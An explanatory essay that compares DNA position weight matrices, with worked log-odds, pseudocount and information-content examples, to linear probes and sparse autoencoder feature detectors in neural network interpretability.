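# Position Weight Matrices as a Model for Detecting Features in Neural Networks, and the Limits of Fixed-Length Matching

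## Motifs in DNA and features in neural networks

A position weight matrix is a table that biologists use to find short recurring patterns in DNA, with one number for each possible letter at each position of the pattern. A program lines the table up with a stretch of DNA, adds up the numbers for the letters there, and reports a match if the total reaches a cutoff. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how artificial neural networks work inside, detect concepts in a network in much the same way. They take the list of numbers that the network computes for a word of text, multiply each by a learned weight, add up the products and apply a cutoff. The first weight matrix dates from 1982, so biologists have had four decades to learn where the method fails. Whether their findings apply to networks depends on how similar the two methods are.

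### Sites, motifs and the consensus word

DNA can be searched as a long string of four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for its four chemical bases. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to the DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies that gene into RNA. Each transcription factor binds short stretches of DNA, typically 6 to 14 letters long according to *DISPARE*, a paper on refining weight matrices. The stretches that one protein binds resemble each other. Biologists call each of these stretches a site. A motif is a model of the pattern that the sites share.

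The simplest such model is a consensus sequence, which lists the most frequent letter at each position across the aligned known sites. This is good enough for some proteins. The bacterial enzyme EcoRI, which cuts up the DNA of invading viruses, recognises the sequence GAATTC, and a single wrong letter makes it cut several orders of magnitude less well. *DNA binding sites* (Stormo, 2000), a short history of the field, contrasts such enzymes with the proteins that regulate genes. A defence against viruses has to be all or nothing, whereas regulation benefits from sites that bind with different strengths. A cell needs some proteins in far larger amounts than others, and varying the binding strength is one way to achieve this.

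The variety makes exact matching a poor search method. Stormo's example uses six sites from the bacterium *E. coli*, published in 1975. They come from promoters, the places where the enzyme that copies genes attaches to the DNA, and their sequences are TACGAT, TATAAT, TATAAT, GATACT, TATGAT and TATGTT. The consensus is TATAAT. A search for that exact word finds two of the six sites and gives a match about once in 4,000 letters of the genome. Allowing one wrong letter finds a third site, but gives a match every 200 letters. Allowing two wrong letters finds all six, but gives a match every 30 letters, which is far too many to be useful in a genome of millions. A looser word, TATRNT, where R stands for A or G and N for any letter, does better, finding four of the six sites with a match every 500 letters. But the method gives the biologist no rule for choosing how to loosen the search.

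In larger collections, a smaller share of sites match the consensus exactly. Schneider (2002), in *Consensus Sequence Zen*, counted 14 exact copies of TATAAT among 291 sites of this kind. Exact copies are rare because the most common letters at the three middle positions occur in only 49%, 58% and 54% of sites, so few sites have all three. Among human splice acceptor sites, which mark where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA, one in 270 matches the strict consensus.

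Schneider also describes the consequences of such misses. Experimenters studying a bacterial protein called Fis knew that a certain promoter contained a second binding site but did not locate it, apparently because two of its letters differed from the accepted consensus. A statistical model that Schneider's group built from 60 known Fis sites located it, and a binding experiment confirmed it. In another case, researchers proposed that a change from T to C at a splice site caused a hereditary colon cancer. T is the consensus letter at that position, but C is nearly as common there, and 2 of 20 healthy people carried the change. Schneider was campaigning against consensus sequences and chose his cases accordingly, but the count of 14 in 291 does not depend on that choice.

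A weight matrix records how strongly each position prefers each letter, which the consensus leaves out. The weights are usually log-odds scores, logarithms of how much more common a letter is in sites than elsewhere. In the matrix that Stormo prints for the same promoter region, a T in the first position adds 17 to the score and an A subtracts 38, while in the third position a T adds 8 and an A still adds 1. TATAAT gets the maximum score, 85. The other sites score 66 for TATGAT, 50 for both TACGAT and TATGTT, and 42 for GATACT. TGTAAG differs from the consensus at two letters, as GATACT does, so a search that tolerates two mismatches accepts both. But the mismatches in TGTAAG are at positions where real sites hardly ever vary, and it scores −49. A cutoff of 40 therefore keeps all six sites and rejects TGTAAG. This example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the matrix, which comes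 from a much larger collection of promoters that may well include these six.

### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers of two types alternate: attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers communicate. Each layer reads from a running total and adds its own output back in. The total is the residual stream, and for the token at position t, after L layers, it is

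xₜ = eₜ + oₜ,₁ + oₜ,₂ + … + oₜ,L

where eₜ is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer at that token. The vector that a network computes at one layer for one token is an activation. In the residual stream its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

A single number in an activation usually does not stand for one recognisable thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. Networks trained on DNA pose a similar problem. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from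 Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, object to reading motifs off single units because several neurons jointly represent one pattern and single units partly duplicate each other.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual model of it is a direction in the space of activations. Bricken and colleagues write an activation x as a weighted sum of such directions:

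x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a unit vector, and each f(x) measures how active the corresponding feature is on the input x. Most of the f(x) should be zero for any given input, since a word of text has few of the properties that text can have.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent as points around a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, but Lee and colleagues point out that success with one feature in one model is little evidence about another feature or another model. The failure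 of a linear detector can also mislead. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear detectors for "black stone" and "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Detectors for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% on the same network, so the information did lie along a direction, but the experimenters had first labelled the stones by colour instead of by player.

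The weak version is enough for detection. The circle doesn't rule out a linear detector for "Monday", because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others.

### Two ways to learn a detector

If a researcher knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples, the standard tool is a linear probe. As *Probing the Probes* (2025) sets it out, one collects activations from inputs that contain the concept and from inputs that do not, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. For an activation of n numbers the classifier computes

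s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

and declares the concept present when s(x) is above zero. The constant c only moves the cutoff. The weights w form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the two classes, and researchers commonly treat that vector as the direction of the concept. Strictly, the direction that best reads a concept out of an activation need not be the direction along which the network wrote it in. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of vision networks, keeps the two apart, because activations also contain variation that has nothing to do with the concept.

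A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few active features, in the form given above. It computes the activity of feature i as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, uᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

where uᵢ is a learned vector of weights, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and cᵢ is a learned constant. Training penalises two things, the error in reconstructing x and the total activity of the features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The max in the formula is already a cutoff: a feature stays at zero until its weighted sum exceeds −cᵢ. (Other SAEs set the cutoff differently.) Without labels, though, the features arrive without names, and somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds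 to.

### Score, cutoff, match

In both fields, a program computes a score for each place in the data and declares a match wherever the score is above a cutoff. In DNA, a place is a window of consecutive letters as long as the motif, and the program moves the window along one letter at a time. In a language model, a place is usually a single token. Methods for deciding whether a whole text contains a concept commonly keep only the highest score. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept detection, takes the maximum over the tokens of a text. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does the same in a network that takes DNA as input, recording each unit's strongest response to any window of the sequence. Other methods combine scores across layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes one that compares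 a text with a concept direction at every layer, merges the results into a single number and applies the cutoff to that number.

Any such detector can go wrong in two ways.

| | Score reaches the cutoff | Score falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern present** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Pattern absent** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true presences that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN), and the false negative rate is the share it misses. Specificity is the share of true absences that it leaves alone, TN/(TN + FP), and the false positive rate is the share it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged places where the pattern is present, TP/(TP + FP), so it also depends on how common the pattern is. Lowering the cutoff never reduces sensitivity and never raises specificity. For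 example, switching from the exact word to the two-mismatch rule raises sensitivity on Stormo's six promoters from a third to 100%, but also increases the number of matches in the genome more than a hundredfold.

Stormo and his colleagues built the first weight matrix in 1982 to find the places where *E. coli* begins translating RNA into protein. They trained a perceptron, a very simple neural network, on examples of sites and non-sites, and used its weights as the matrix instead of deriving them from letter frequencies. Linear probes are trained the same way, but on activations instead of letters. On sequences outside the training set, the matrix was more sensitive and more precise than the best consensus method then available.

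The closest modern link is *Automated Protein Motif Localization using Concept Activation Vectors*, by Shamail and McWhite (2025). They used ESM-C, a language model trained on protein sequences, to search for motifs in proteins, which are strings over twenty amino acids. For each of 69 motifs, they cut out windows with and without the motif, averaged the model's activations over each window, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They then moved a window of fixed length along new proteins and took the inner product of each window's average activation with the classifier's weights. On one fruit fly protein, a cutoff of about five on this inner product separated the annotated regions from the rest. In a benchmark of roughly 690 proteins, counting a hit when the window covered at least a tenth of the annotated region, they report 867 true positives, 55 false positives and 179 false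 negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 94%.

These figures are good, but we can learn little from them about the cutoff. For each protein, Shamail and McWhite kept as many top-scoring windows as there were annotated motifs, so the annotations determined the number of matches. They also don't report the number of true negatives, which is needed to calculate specificity.

Even so, this is a method for finding motifs in proteins, not a general theory of how networks detect features. The comparison between weight matrices and feature detectors combines separate lines of work that mostly do not cite each other. Shared vocabulary does not necessarily mean a shared method, either. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) sorts SAE features into "motif families", but it builds these from token co-occurrence graphs and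 uses no weight matrix.

Each part of the biologists' experience has to be checked separately to see whether it carries over to neural networks. The scores may not mean the same thing, since a matrix entry is usually a log-odds score computed from counts, while a probe's weight is learned in training. A cutoff chosen on one dataset may not give the same error rates on the next. The fixed length of the window is a third difficulty, and it already causes problems in proteins. When Shamail and McWhite required a window to cover the whole annotated region, their true positives fell to 205 out of 1,046. Context is a fourth difficulty, because a letter of DNA is the same whatever stands next to it, whereas the activation at a token already contains information that attention layers have brought in from other tokens.

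## Building a log-odds matrix from aligned sites

Biologists can build a weight matrix from known sites by counting letters, dividing and taking logarithms. An invented example is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that experiments on one protein have turned up ten sites, each four letters long:

TAGC, TAGC, TAGC, TAGT, TAGT, TAAC, TAAC, TAAT, TAAT, AAGT

The arithmetic is the same for real motifs, which are longer and often come from much larger collections of sites. *Analysis of Genomic Sequence Motifs for Deciphering Transcription Factor Binding* (Boeva, 2016) shows a motif based on 17,781 regions of the genome.

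### From counts to scores

Counting the letters at each position gives the position frequency matrix.

| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| T | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

JASPAR, an open-access database of transcription factor motifs, stores motifs in this form, and users convert them to scores. Stormo (2015) warns in *DNA Motif Databases and Their Uses* that some papers use "PWM" for a table of frequencies, so readers need to check which kind of table a paper uses.

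Dividing each count by ten turns it into a frequency, and the frequencies already form a model of the sites. Under this model, the probability of a word is the product of its four frequencies, which for TAGC is 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. No site in the sample begins with C, so the model gives CAGC a probability of zero, however well its other letters match. Ten sites are too few to justify ruling out C. If one in ten of all the protein's sites began with C, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them 35% of the time.

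Pseudocounts remove the zeros. A common method adds a small total, k, to each column and divides it among the letters in proportion to the background:

pᵢ(b) = (nᵢ(b) + k·q(b)) / (N + k)

Here nᵢ(b) is the count of letter b at position i, N is the number of sites, and q(b) is the probability of b under the background, the model of DNA with no site present. The example uses k = 1 and a background of 0.25 for every letter, which raises each count by 0.25 and each column total from 10 to 11. The probability of T at position 1 becomes 9.25/11 = 0.841, and the probability of any unseen letter becomes 0.25/11 = 0.023.

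The last step is to divide by the background and take the logarithm:

wᵢ(b) = log₂(pᵢ(b) / q(b))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. For T at position 1 the ratio is 0.841/0.25 = 3.36, which is 1.75 bits. The full matrix is:

| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.14 | +1.90 | +0.63 | −3.46 |
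| C | −3.46 | −3.46 | −3.46 | +0.93 |
| G | −3.46 | −3.46 | +1.18 | −3.46 |
| T | +1.75 | −3.46 | −3.46 | +0.93 |

A letter has a positive score at a position if it is more common there in the sites than in the background. The letter A has a negative score at position 1, even though one site has it there, because one in ten is less than the one in four expected by chance.

To score new DNA, a program adds up the matrix entry for the letter at each position. The stretch GTAGTC contains three four-letter windows. GTAG scores −9.75, TAGT scores 5.77 and AGTC scores −7.12, so the middle window is the only plausible site. TAGT and TAGC share the highest possible score, 5.77 (5.76 if the entries are rounded before adding). Among the other known sites, TAAC and TAAT score 5.21 and AAGT scores 2.88.

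### Why the scores add up

The sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a word is under two models. If the word s = s₁s₂s₃s₄ is a site, its probability is

P(s | site) = p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × p₃(s₃) × p₄(s₄)

and if it is ordinary DNA, its probability is

P(s | background) = q(s₁) × q(s₂) × q(s₃) × q(s₄)

Dividing the first by the second gives a product of four ratios. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

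log₂ [P(s | site) / P(s | background)] = w₁(s₁) + w₂(s₂) + w₃(s₃) + w₄(s₄)

A score of 5.77 therefore means the word is about 54 times as probable under the site model as under the background, and a score of zero means it is equally probable under both.

This formula took several years to develop. In *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity*, Ruan and Stormo (2017) credit Harr and colleagues with the first probability model, for *E. coli* promoters, and Staden with the switch to logarithms, which made the model additive. Schneider and colleagues added division by the background in 1986.

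van Nimwegen (2007), in *Finding regulatory elements and regulatory motifs*, distinguishes the probability that a site has a given sequence from the probability that a given sequence is a site. Calculating the second from a window's score requires Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihood ratio by the odds that the window is a site before its letters are considered. If one window in a thousand is a site, a window that scores 5.77 has only about a 5% chance of being one.

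The derivation writes both probabilities as products, which assumes that letters at different positions are independent, both in sites and in the background. Without that assumption, the second factor in the site model would be the probability of s₂ given s₁, the third would depend on both earlier letters, and the logarithm would no longer split into one fixed number per letter and position.

The loss shows in a second set of ten sites, which contains TAGC five times, TAAT four times and AAGT once. The counts at each position are the same as in the first set, so the matrix is the same, and TAAC again scores 5.21. But in this set an A at position 3 is always followed by T, so no site ends in AC. The matrix cannot record this because each entry covers only one letter at one position.

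Biologists accept the loss of information about dependence between positions because keeping it would require far more data. For a motif of ten letters, a full table needs a probability for each of about a million possible sequences, whereas a matrix needs 40 entries. Researchers have studied separately how often letters in real sites depend on the letters around them.

### How large the pseudocount should be

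The pseudocount k has little effect on the scores of letters that occur in the sample, but a large effect on the scores of unseen letters. If k falls from 1 to 0.01, the score of T at position 1 rises from 1.75 to 1.85, but the score of an unseen letter drops from −3.46 to −9.97. The score of CAGC, which has one unseen letter and three good matches, falls from +0.56 to −5.71. The choice of k, which does not depend on the data, can therefore decide whether one unseen letter only lowers a sequence's score or rules the sequence out.

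Nishida, Frith and Nakai (2008), in *Pseudocounts for transcription factor binding sites*, used simulation to look for the best pseudocount. They generated artificial sites from the letter frequencies of matrices in a public database, built new matrices from those sites with various pseudocounts, and compared the results with the original frequencies. Many matrices had a best value, though it differed somewhat with the measure of closeness. It depended on the motif but not on the number of sites, and motifs with less conserved positions needed larger pseudocounts. For practical use, they suggest a total of 0.8 per position, which would give the unseen letters in the example a score of −3.75.

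The simulation scored matrices on how well they recovered known frequencies, which is a different task from finding sites in a genome. Its result is still the best available reason to choose a value close to 1 rather than one picked by habit.

If the best total pseudocount, k, stays constant as the sample grows, it has less and less effect on the probabilities. With 100 sites in the same proportions and k = 1, an unseen letter would score −6.66, as it should, because absence from 100 sites is stronger evidence than absence from ten. *A General Pairwise Interaction Model Provides an Accurate Description* reports no significant effect from changing the pseudocounts and attributes this to the large number of observations.

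Pseudocounts based only on background frequencies don't account for similarities between letters, which matter more for proteins than for DNA. *Position Weight Matrix, Gibbs Sampler, and the Associated Significance Tests* gives the example of ten aligned protein motifs with only lysine and arginine at one position and only glutamic acid at another. Histidine appears at neither position, but it is more likely to occur at the first because it is positively charged, like lysine and arginine. The simple formula still adds the same pseudocount for histidine at both positions.

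Another option is to limit the scores directly. *MotifMap*, a collection of genome-wide maps of motif sites, uses no pseudocounts and replaces the logarithm with a straight line when a letter's frequency is below about a third of its background frequency. With its settings, a letter with frequency zero scores −3.

### What the background changes

G and C do not always make up half of a genome. In the fruit fly, A and T each make up 29.7% of the DNA and C and G each 20.3%, according to *Studying the functional conservation of cis-regulatory modules and their transcriptional output*. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, C and G each make up about 33% and A and T about 17%. If we put these frequencies in the denominator and keep the example's site probabilities, the scores change as follows.

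| Word | Uniform background | Fruit fly | *P. aeruginosa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGC | 5.77 | 5.87 | 6.10 |
| TAGT | 5.77 | 5.32 | 7.09 |
| TAAT | 5.21 | 4.21 | 7.53 |

Changing the background changes how the words rank as well as their scores. TAGC and TAGT tie under the uniform background, but TAGC scores higher under the fruit fly background. In *P. aeruginosa*, TAAT scores highest even though G is more common than A at position 3 of the known sites, because A is rarer than G in that genome. A log-odds score compares how probable a word is under the model of the known sites with how probable it is under the background, so the same ten sites give a different detector in each genome.

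In *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification*, Erill and O'Neill (2009) compared a score that corrects for the frequency of each letter in the genome with one that ranks words the same way as a score that assumes a uniform background. On random sequences with 66% G and C, or 66% A and T, the corrected scores found sites more efficiently. In real genomes they did no better, and sometimes clearly worse.

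The correction did worst at finding the binding sites of the protein Fur in *P. aeruginosa*, where it should have worked best. Fur sites are 71% A and T, and the genome is 67% G and C, so the sites should stand out. But letters in this genome do not occur independently of one another. Stretches of 20 letters that are 70% A and T are more than twice as common as in random DNA of the same overall composition, and many have other functions. The correction gave these stretches high scores too.

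The corrected score in this test also multiplied each log-odds term by the letter's frequency among the known sites, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background. The explanation still applies to any score that divides by single-letter frequencies, because such a score treats ordinary DNA as a random string and makes a run of A and T look rarer than it is. Erill and O'Neill also found that every method did better on random sequence than on the *E. coli* genome, even though the genome's four letters are almost equally common. A matrix that works well on random sequence may therefore do worse on a real genome.

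Some researchers choose a uniform background on purpose. *The emergence and evolution of gene expression in genome regions*, a study of bacterial promoters, uses one with the stated aim of testing the same matrices against sequences of varied composition.

### Information content and sequence logos

Positions differ in how much they help to tell a site from the background. The usual measure is information content, which for position i is

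ICᵢ = Σ fᵢ(b) × log₂(fᵢ(b) / q(b))

where f is the raw frequency, without pseudocounts, and the sum runs over the four letters. (A letter with frequency zero contributes nothing.) At position 1 this is 0.9 × 1.85 + 0.1 × (−1.32) = 1.53 bits. Position 2 has 2.00 bits, the maximum for four equally common letters, because every site has an A there. Positions 3 and 4 have 1.03 and 1.00 bits. A position where all four letters were equally frequent would have none.

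A sequence logo displays these numbers as stacks of letters. The height of each stack is the information content of the position, and each letter takes up a share of the height equal to its frequency, with the most frequent on top. In the example's logo, the first stack is a T of 1.38 bits above an A of 0.15 bits. The second is a single A of 2.00 bits, the third is a G of 0.62 bits above an A of 0.41 bits, and the fourth is a C and a T of 0.50 bits each. The stack heights show that position 2 is stricter than position 4.

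The formula multiplies each letter's log-odds score by that letter's frequency in the sites and adds up the results. The motif's information content, 5.56 bits here, is therefore the average score of the known sites, as Stormo points out. The two are exactly equal only for a matrix without pseudocounts; with pseudocounts, the ten sites average 5.25 bits. The average doesn't show how much scores vary between sites, and Schneider later developed a way to measure the information in individual sites. In the example, five sites score above 5.56 bits and five below, so a cutoff at the average would miss half of them.

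Adding up the information at each position again assumes that the positions are independent. Schneider and his colleagues, who introduced the measure in 1986, stated this assumption. For the sites where *E. coli* begins translating RNA, they also calculated the information from pairs of letters instead of single letters and got the same total. They had too few sites to do this for most other motifs.

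Small samples also bias the information content upward. With a single known site, every observed frequency would be 1 and every position would appear to carry 2 bits. A standard correction subtracts about 3/(2N ln 2) bits per position, where N is the number of sites. For ten sites this is 0.22 bits per position, which would lower the example's total from 5.56 to about 4.7 bits.

Information content (IC) also roughly indicates how often a motif occurs by chance. *Enhancer architecture and chromatin accessibility constrain phenotypic space during Drosophila development* approximates the probability of a chance match as 2^−IC, which is one position in 47 for the example. The promoter element with the consensus TATAAT has only 3.98 bits in the bacterial promoter study, or one position in 16. *Reliable scaling of position weight matrices for binding strength comparisons* reports a higher average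 of 13.2 bits for its matrices and mentions a yeast protein with 47 bits.

These figures can be compared with the log₂(G/M) bits needed to single out M sites among G positions. Erill and O'Neill apply this formula to CRP, an *E. coli* protein with 210 confirmed sites, and find that it needs at least 14 bits. Its motif has 10.09 bits, enough to narrow the genome down to about 4,300 places. The rest of the information must come from something other than the separate letter preferences at each position. Erill and O'Neill suggest the curvature of the DNA and cooperation with other proteins.

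In searches of the *E. coli* genome, giving the more informative positions extra weight in the score did worse than the plain sum. O'Neill had earlier proposed this weighting, and the weighted scores do rank sites well by how strongly the protein binds them. But extra weight on a few strict positions lets more sequences through by chance, since fewer letters have to be right. The disadvantage averaged 15.1% for Fis, whose motif is weakly conserved, and 0.3% for LexA, whose motif is strongly conserved.

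Researchers define this measure in two ways. The formula above gives the average log-odds score. The other definition instead subtracts the uncertainty about a letter in a site from the uncertainty about a letter in the genome. The two agree when all letters are equally common in the background, but they can differ when the background is non-uniform. For Fur in *P. aeruginosa*, the first gives 20.72 bits and the second 13.69.

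### Scores as binding energies

Statistics alone would justify the matrix, but many biologists also read its scores as physical quantities. A protein binds tightly to a word if the binding energy is low. Suppose that the energy is a sum of separate contributions from each position:

E(s) = E₁(s₁) + E₂(s₂) + E₃(s₃) + E₄(s₄)

van Nimwegen derives the matrix from this and one further assumption, that functional sites have a certain average energy. The least committal distribution with a fixed average energy, the one with maximum entropy, makes the probability of a word among the sites proportional to exp(−λE(s)), where λ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each position gets its own independent letter probabilities, as in a weight matrix. Taking logarithms, with a uniform background, gives

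wᵢ(b) = −λEᵢ(b) / ln 2 + constant

Differences between scores in one column are then proportional to differences in energy. At position 1 of the example, T's score is 2.89 bits higher than A's, which corresponds to an energy difference of 2.0/λ.

Van Nimwegen justifies the assumption about average energy by arguing that many proteins switch between a low and a high concentration in the cell. A working site has to be empty at the low concentration and occupied at the high one, which confines its energy to a range. If the concentration varied smoothly instead, the set of occupied sites would too, and there would be no clear division between sites and other DNA for a matrix to capture.

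The unknown λ limits comparisons between proteins, because 5 bits can correspond to different energies in different matrices. *Reliable scaling* estimates λ for each protein, but the binding measurements it uses come from a single protein family.

Ruan and Stormo examine a more basic problem, which is that binding saturates. The probability that a protein occupies the word s is

P(bound | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(s) − μ))

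where μ rises with the protein's concentration and energies are in units of kT, the scale of thermal motion. When the protein is scarce, this probability is nearly proportional to exp(−E(s)) and the energy reading works. When it is plentiful, the best words are already almost always occupied, and differences in energy between them barely show. In one of their simulations, changing a C to an A costs 1.69 kT wherever it happens. In the best word this lowers occupancy from 0.95 to 0.79, but in a word with one mismatch elsewhere it lowers it from 0.62 to 0.23. Positions that contribute independently to the energy therefore look dependent in the counts.

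Ruan and Stormo generated 100 random proteins with eight-letter binding sites and perfectly additive binding energies. They built frequency matrices from the simulated binding and checked how well each matrix reproduced the true order of the strongest 1% of words. They scored the match by squared rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order.

| Data used to build the matrix | Best word occupied 5% of the time | Best word occupied 95% of the time |
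|---|---|---|
| All words, weighted by binding | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Strongest 1%, weighted by binding | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| Strongest 1%, unweighted | 0.840 | 0.840 |

The bottom row is closest to ordinary practice, where a biologist counts each site in a list of strong sites once. Over all possible words, the same matrices score 0.984, so they separate strong from weak binding well, and their errors are mostly in how they rank the strong sites against each other. These errors come from saturation and the choice of sites, not from interactions between positions, because the simulated energies were additive by design.

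The example has another weakness as a table of energies, because it gives every unseen letter the same entry, −3.46, which is set by the pseudocount and the sample size. The matrix would be the same whether a C at position 1 weakened binding tenfold or a thousandfold.

Measuring the energies directly avoids these problems. If positions contribute independently, one need only measure how tightly the protein binds its best word and each word that differs from it by one letter, which takes 13 measurements for a four-letter motif. *True equilibrium measurement of transcription factor-DNA binding affinities using automated polarization microscopy* describes matrices of this kind. A program can also fit the energies by regression to data from experiments that record binding to thousands of sequences at once. In a comparison that Stormo cites, the best programs did this with a model of the binding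 process. The score of a new stretch is still a sum of one number per position, but the numbers no longer come from counts. The numbers in the 1982 perceptron did not come from counts either, and Boeva notes that deep-learning programs for DNA also use weight matrices whose entries need not be log-odds scores.

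## The same score applied to an activation vector

A weight matrix looks up one number per letter, whereas a linear probe multiplies every number in an activation by a weight. The two operations are the same once the letters become numbers. Fostier (2020), in *BLAMM*, a program for scanning genomes, writes A as 1000, C as 0100, G as 0010 and T as 0001. In this code the word TAGT is a vector of sixteen numbers,

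x = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

and the matrix for the ten invented sites, read column by column, is a vector of sixteen weights,

w = (−1.14, −3.46, −3.46, 1.75, 1.90, −3.46, −3.46, −3.46, 0.63, −3.46, 1.18, −3.46, −3.46, 0.93, −3.46, 0.93)

In the dot product w·x, the zeros remove twelve of the weights and leave 1.75 + 1.90 + 1.18 + 0.93 = 5.76, the matrix score of TAGT. With a cutoff C, a sequence counts as a match when w·x − C is above zero, which makes the matrix and its cutoff a linear threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron.

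BLAMM relies on this. It puts the weights of many motifs in one large matrix and the coded DNA in another, then multiplies the two. A neural network layer multiplies its weights by a batch of inputs in the same way, so the search runs well on the same hardware. With two graphics processors, BLAMM scans both strands of the human genome for 1,404 JASPAR motifs in under five minutes.

*Statistical Learning for Detecting Protein-DNA-Binding Sites*, by Martinetz, Gewehr and Kim, uses this code to treat each word of L letters as a point in a space of 4L dimensions. A weight matrix and a cutoff define a flat boundary through this space, and the words on one side are the matches. If the matrix holds raw frequencies instead of logarithms, it is the average of the coded sites. Apart from a shift in the cutoff, scoring a word with this matrix is the same as measuring how far the word lies along the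 line from the centre of all possible words to the centre of the known sites. Interpretability researchers also use this detector and call it difference of means.

Raw frequencies are a poor choice of weights. In the invented example, they give the known site AAGT a score of 2.2 and the word CAGC 2.1, even though no known site starts with C. Log-odds weights give AAGT 2.88 and CAGC 0.56. Martinetz and his co-authors chose the boundary that separates the known sites from the centre of all words by the widest margin. They tested it on 95 sets of real sites, leaving out one site at a time. To find every known site, including the one left out, their detector had to accept about a tenth as many random words as a detector using raw frequencies. They did not compare it with log-odds scores, which might have achieved much of the same reduction.

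### The perceptron of 1982

The first weight matrix came from training a threshold unit to predict where ribosomes start translating RNA into protein. A ribosome usually starts at the letters AUG, a short distance after a stretch called the Shine-Dalgarno sequence, but many places in the RNA of *E. coli* have both and do not start a protein. Stormo recalls that his group tried many consensus sequences, and then a set of rules that combined several of them, but none predicted the starts reliably. They came to suspect that many letters around the start each contribute a little, and that the total determines whether translation starts there. The computer scientist Andrzej Ehrenfeucht suggested using the perceptron algorithm to find the contributions.

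The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and goes through the examples one at a time. If a true site scores too low, it adds the site's code vector to the weights, which raises the weight of every letter the site contains. If a non-site scores too high, it subtracts that vector. If the score is on the correct side, it changes nothing. The algorithm finds a flat boundary between the two sets after a finite number of corrections if one exists, and otherwise keeps making corrections indefinitely.

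Stormo and his colleagues ran it on a library of over 78,000 nucleotides of messenger RNA from *E. coli* and its viruses. Staden (1984), in *Computer methods to locate signals in nucleic acid sequences*, reprints one of the resulting matrices, which covers 101 positions and so has 404 weights. The three largest weights are 66 for A, 75 for U and 107 for G at successive positions, spelling the start signal AUG. The weights for G have a second, lower peak about ten letters earlier, where the Shine-Dalgarno sequence lies. With this matrix, every gene start in the library scores at least 2, and all other places score 1 or less.

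Perfect separation of the training data is weak evidence when a method has 404 adjustable weights, and Stormo did not find it surprising. The matrix's success on sequences outside the training set persuaded him. Shorter matrices did worse, even though a ribosome touches at most 35 to 40 letters. Letters further away may carry information, but extra weights also make any training set easier to separate.

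The perceptron's weights are not log-odds scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning in bits. The algorithm stops as soon as it makes no mistakes, so it may return any of the many boundaries that fit, and doubling all the weights and the cutoff would change no decision. Staden's own matrices are built from letter counts in sites alone, which means non-sites are not required but also cannot improve the matrix. Later programs combined the two approaches. DAMO, one of the methods in *Comparison of discriminative motif optimization using matrix and DNA shape-based models*, uses perceptron learning to tune a weight matrix until it ranks sites above non-sites as well as possible.

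In the early 1990s, several groups trained networks with hidden layers, which can use correlations between positions, to find *E. coli* promoters. These networks separated the training data better than weight matrices did but, according to Stormo, showed no significant improvement on new data.

The same sum appears in networks that learn from sequences without labels. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2018), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines on families of related proteins. This kind of network has one layer for the sequence and one layer of hidden units, and training adjusts the weights between them to make the sequences of the family probable. For a sequence v with N positions, hidden unit μ receives the input

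I_μ(v) = w₁_μ(v₁) + w₂_μ(v₂) + … + w_N_μ(v_N)

with one weight for each position and amino acid. Tubiana and his co-authors note that this has the form of a weight-matrix score. The unit then converts the input into an activity, and training also shapes the conversion, which can be nearly a straight line or nearly an on-off switch.

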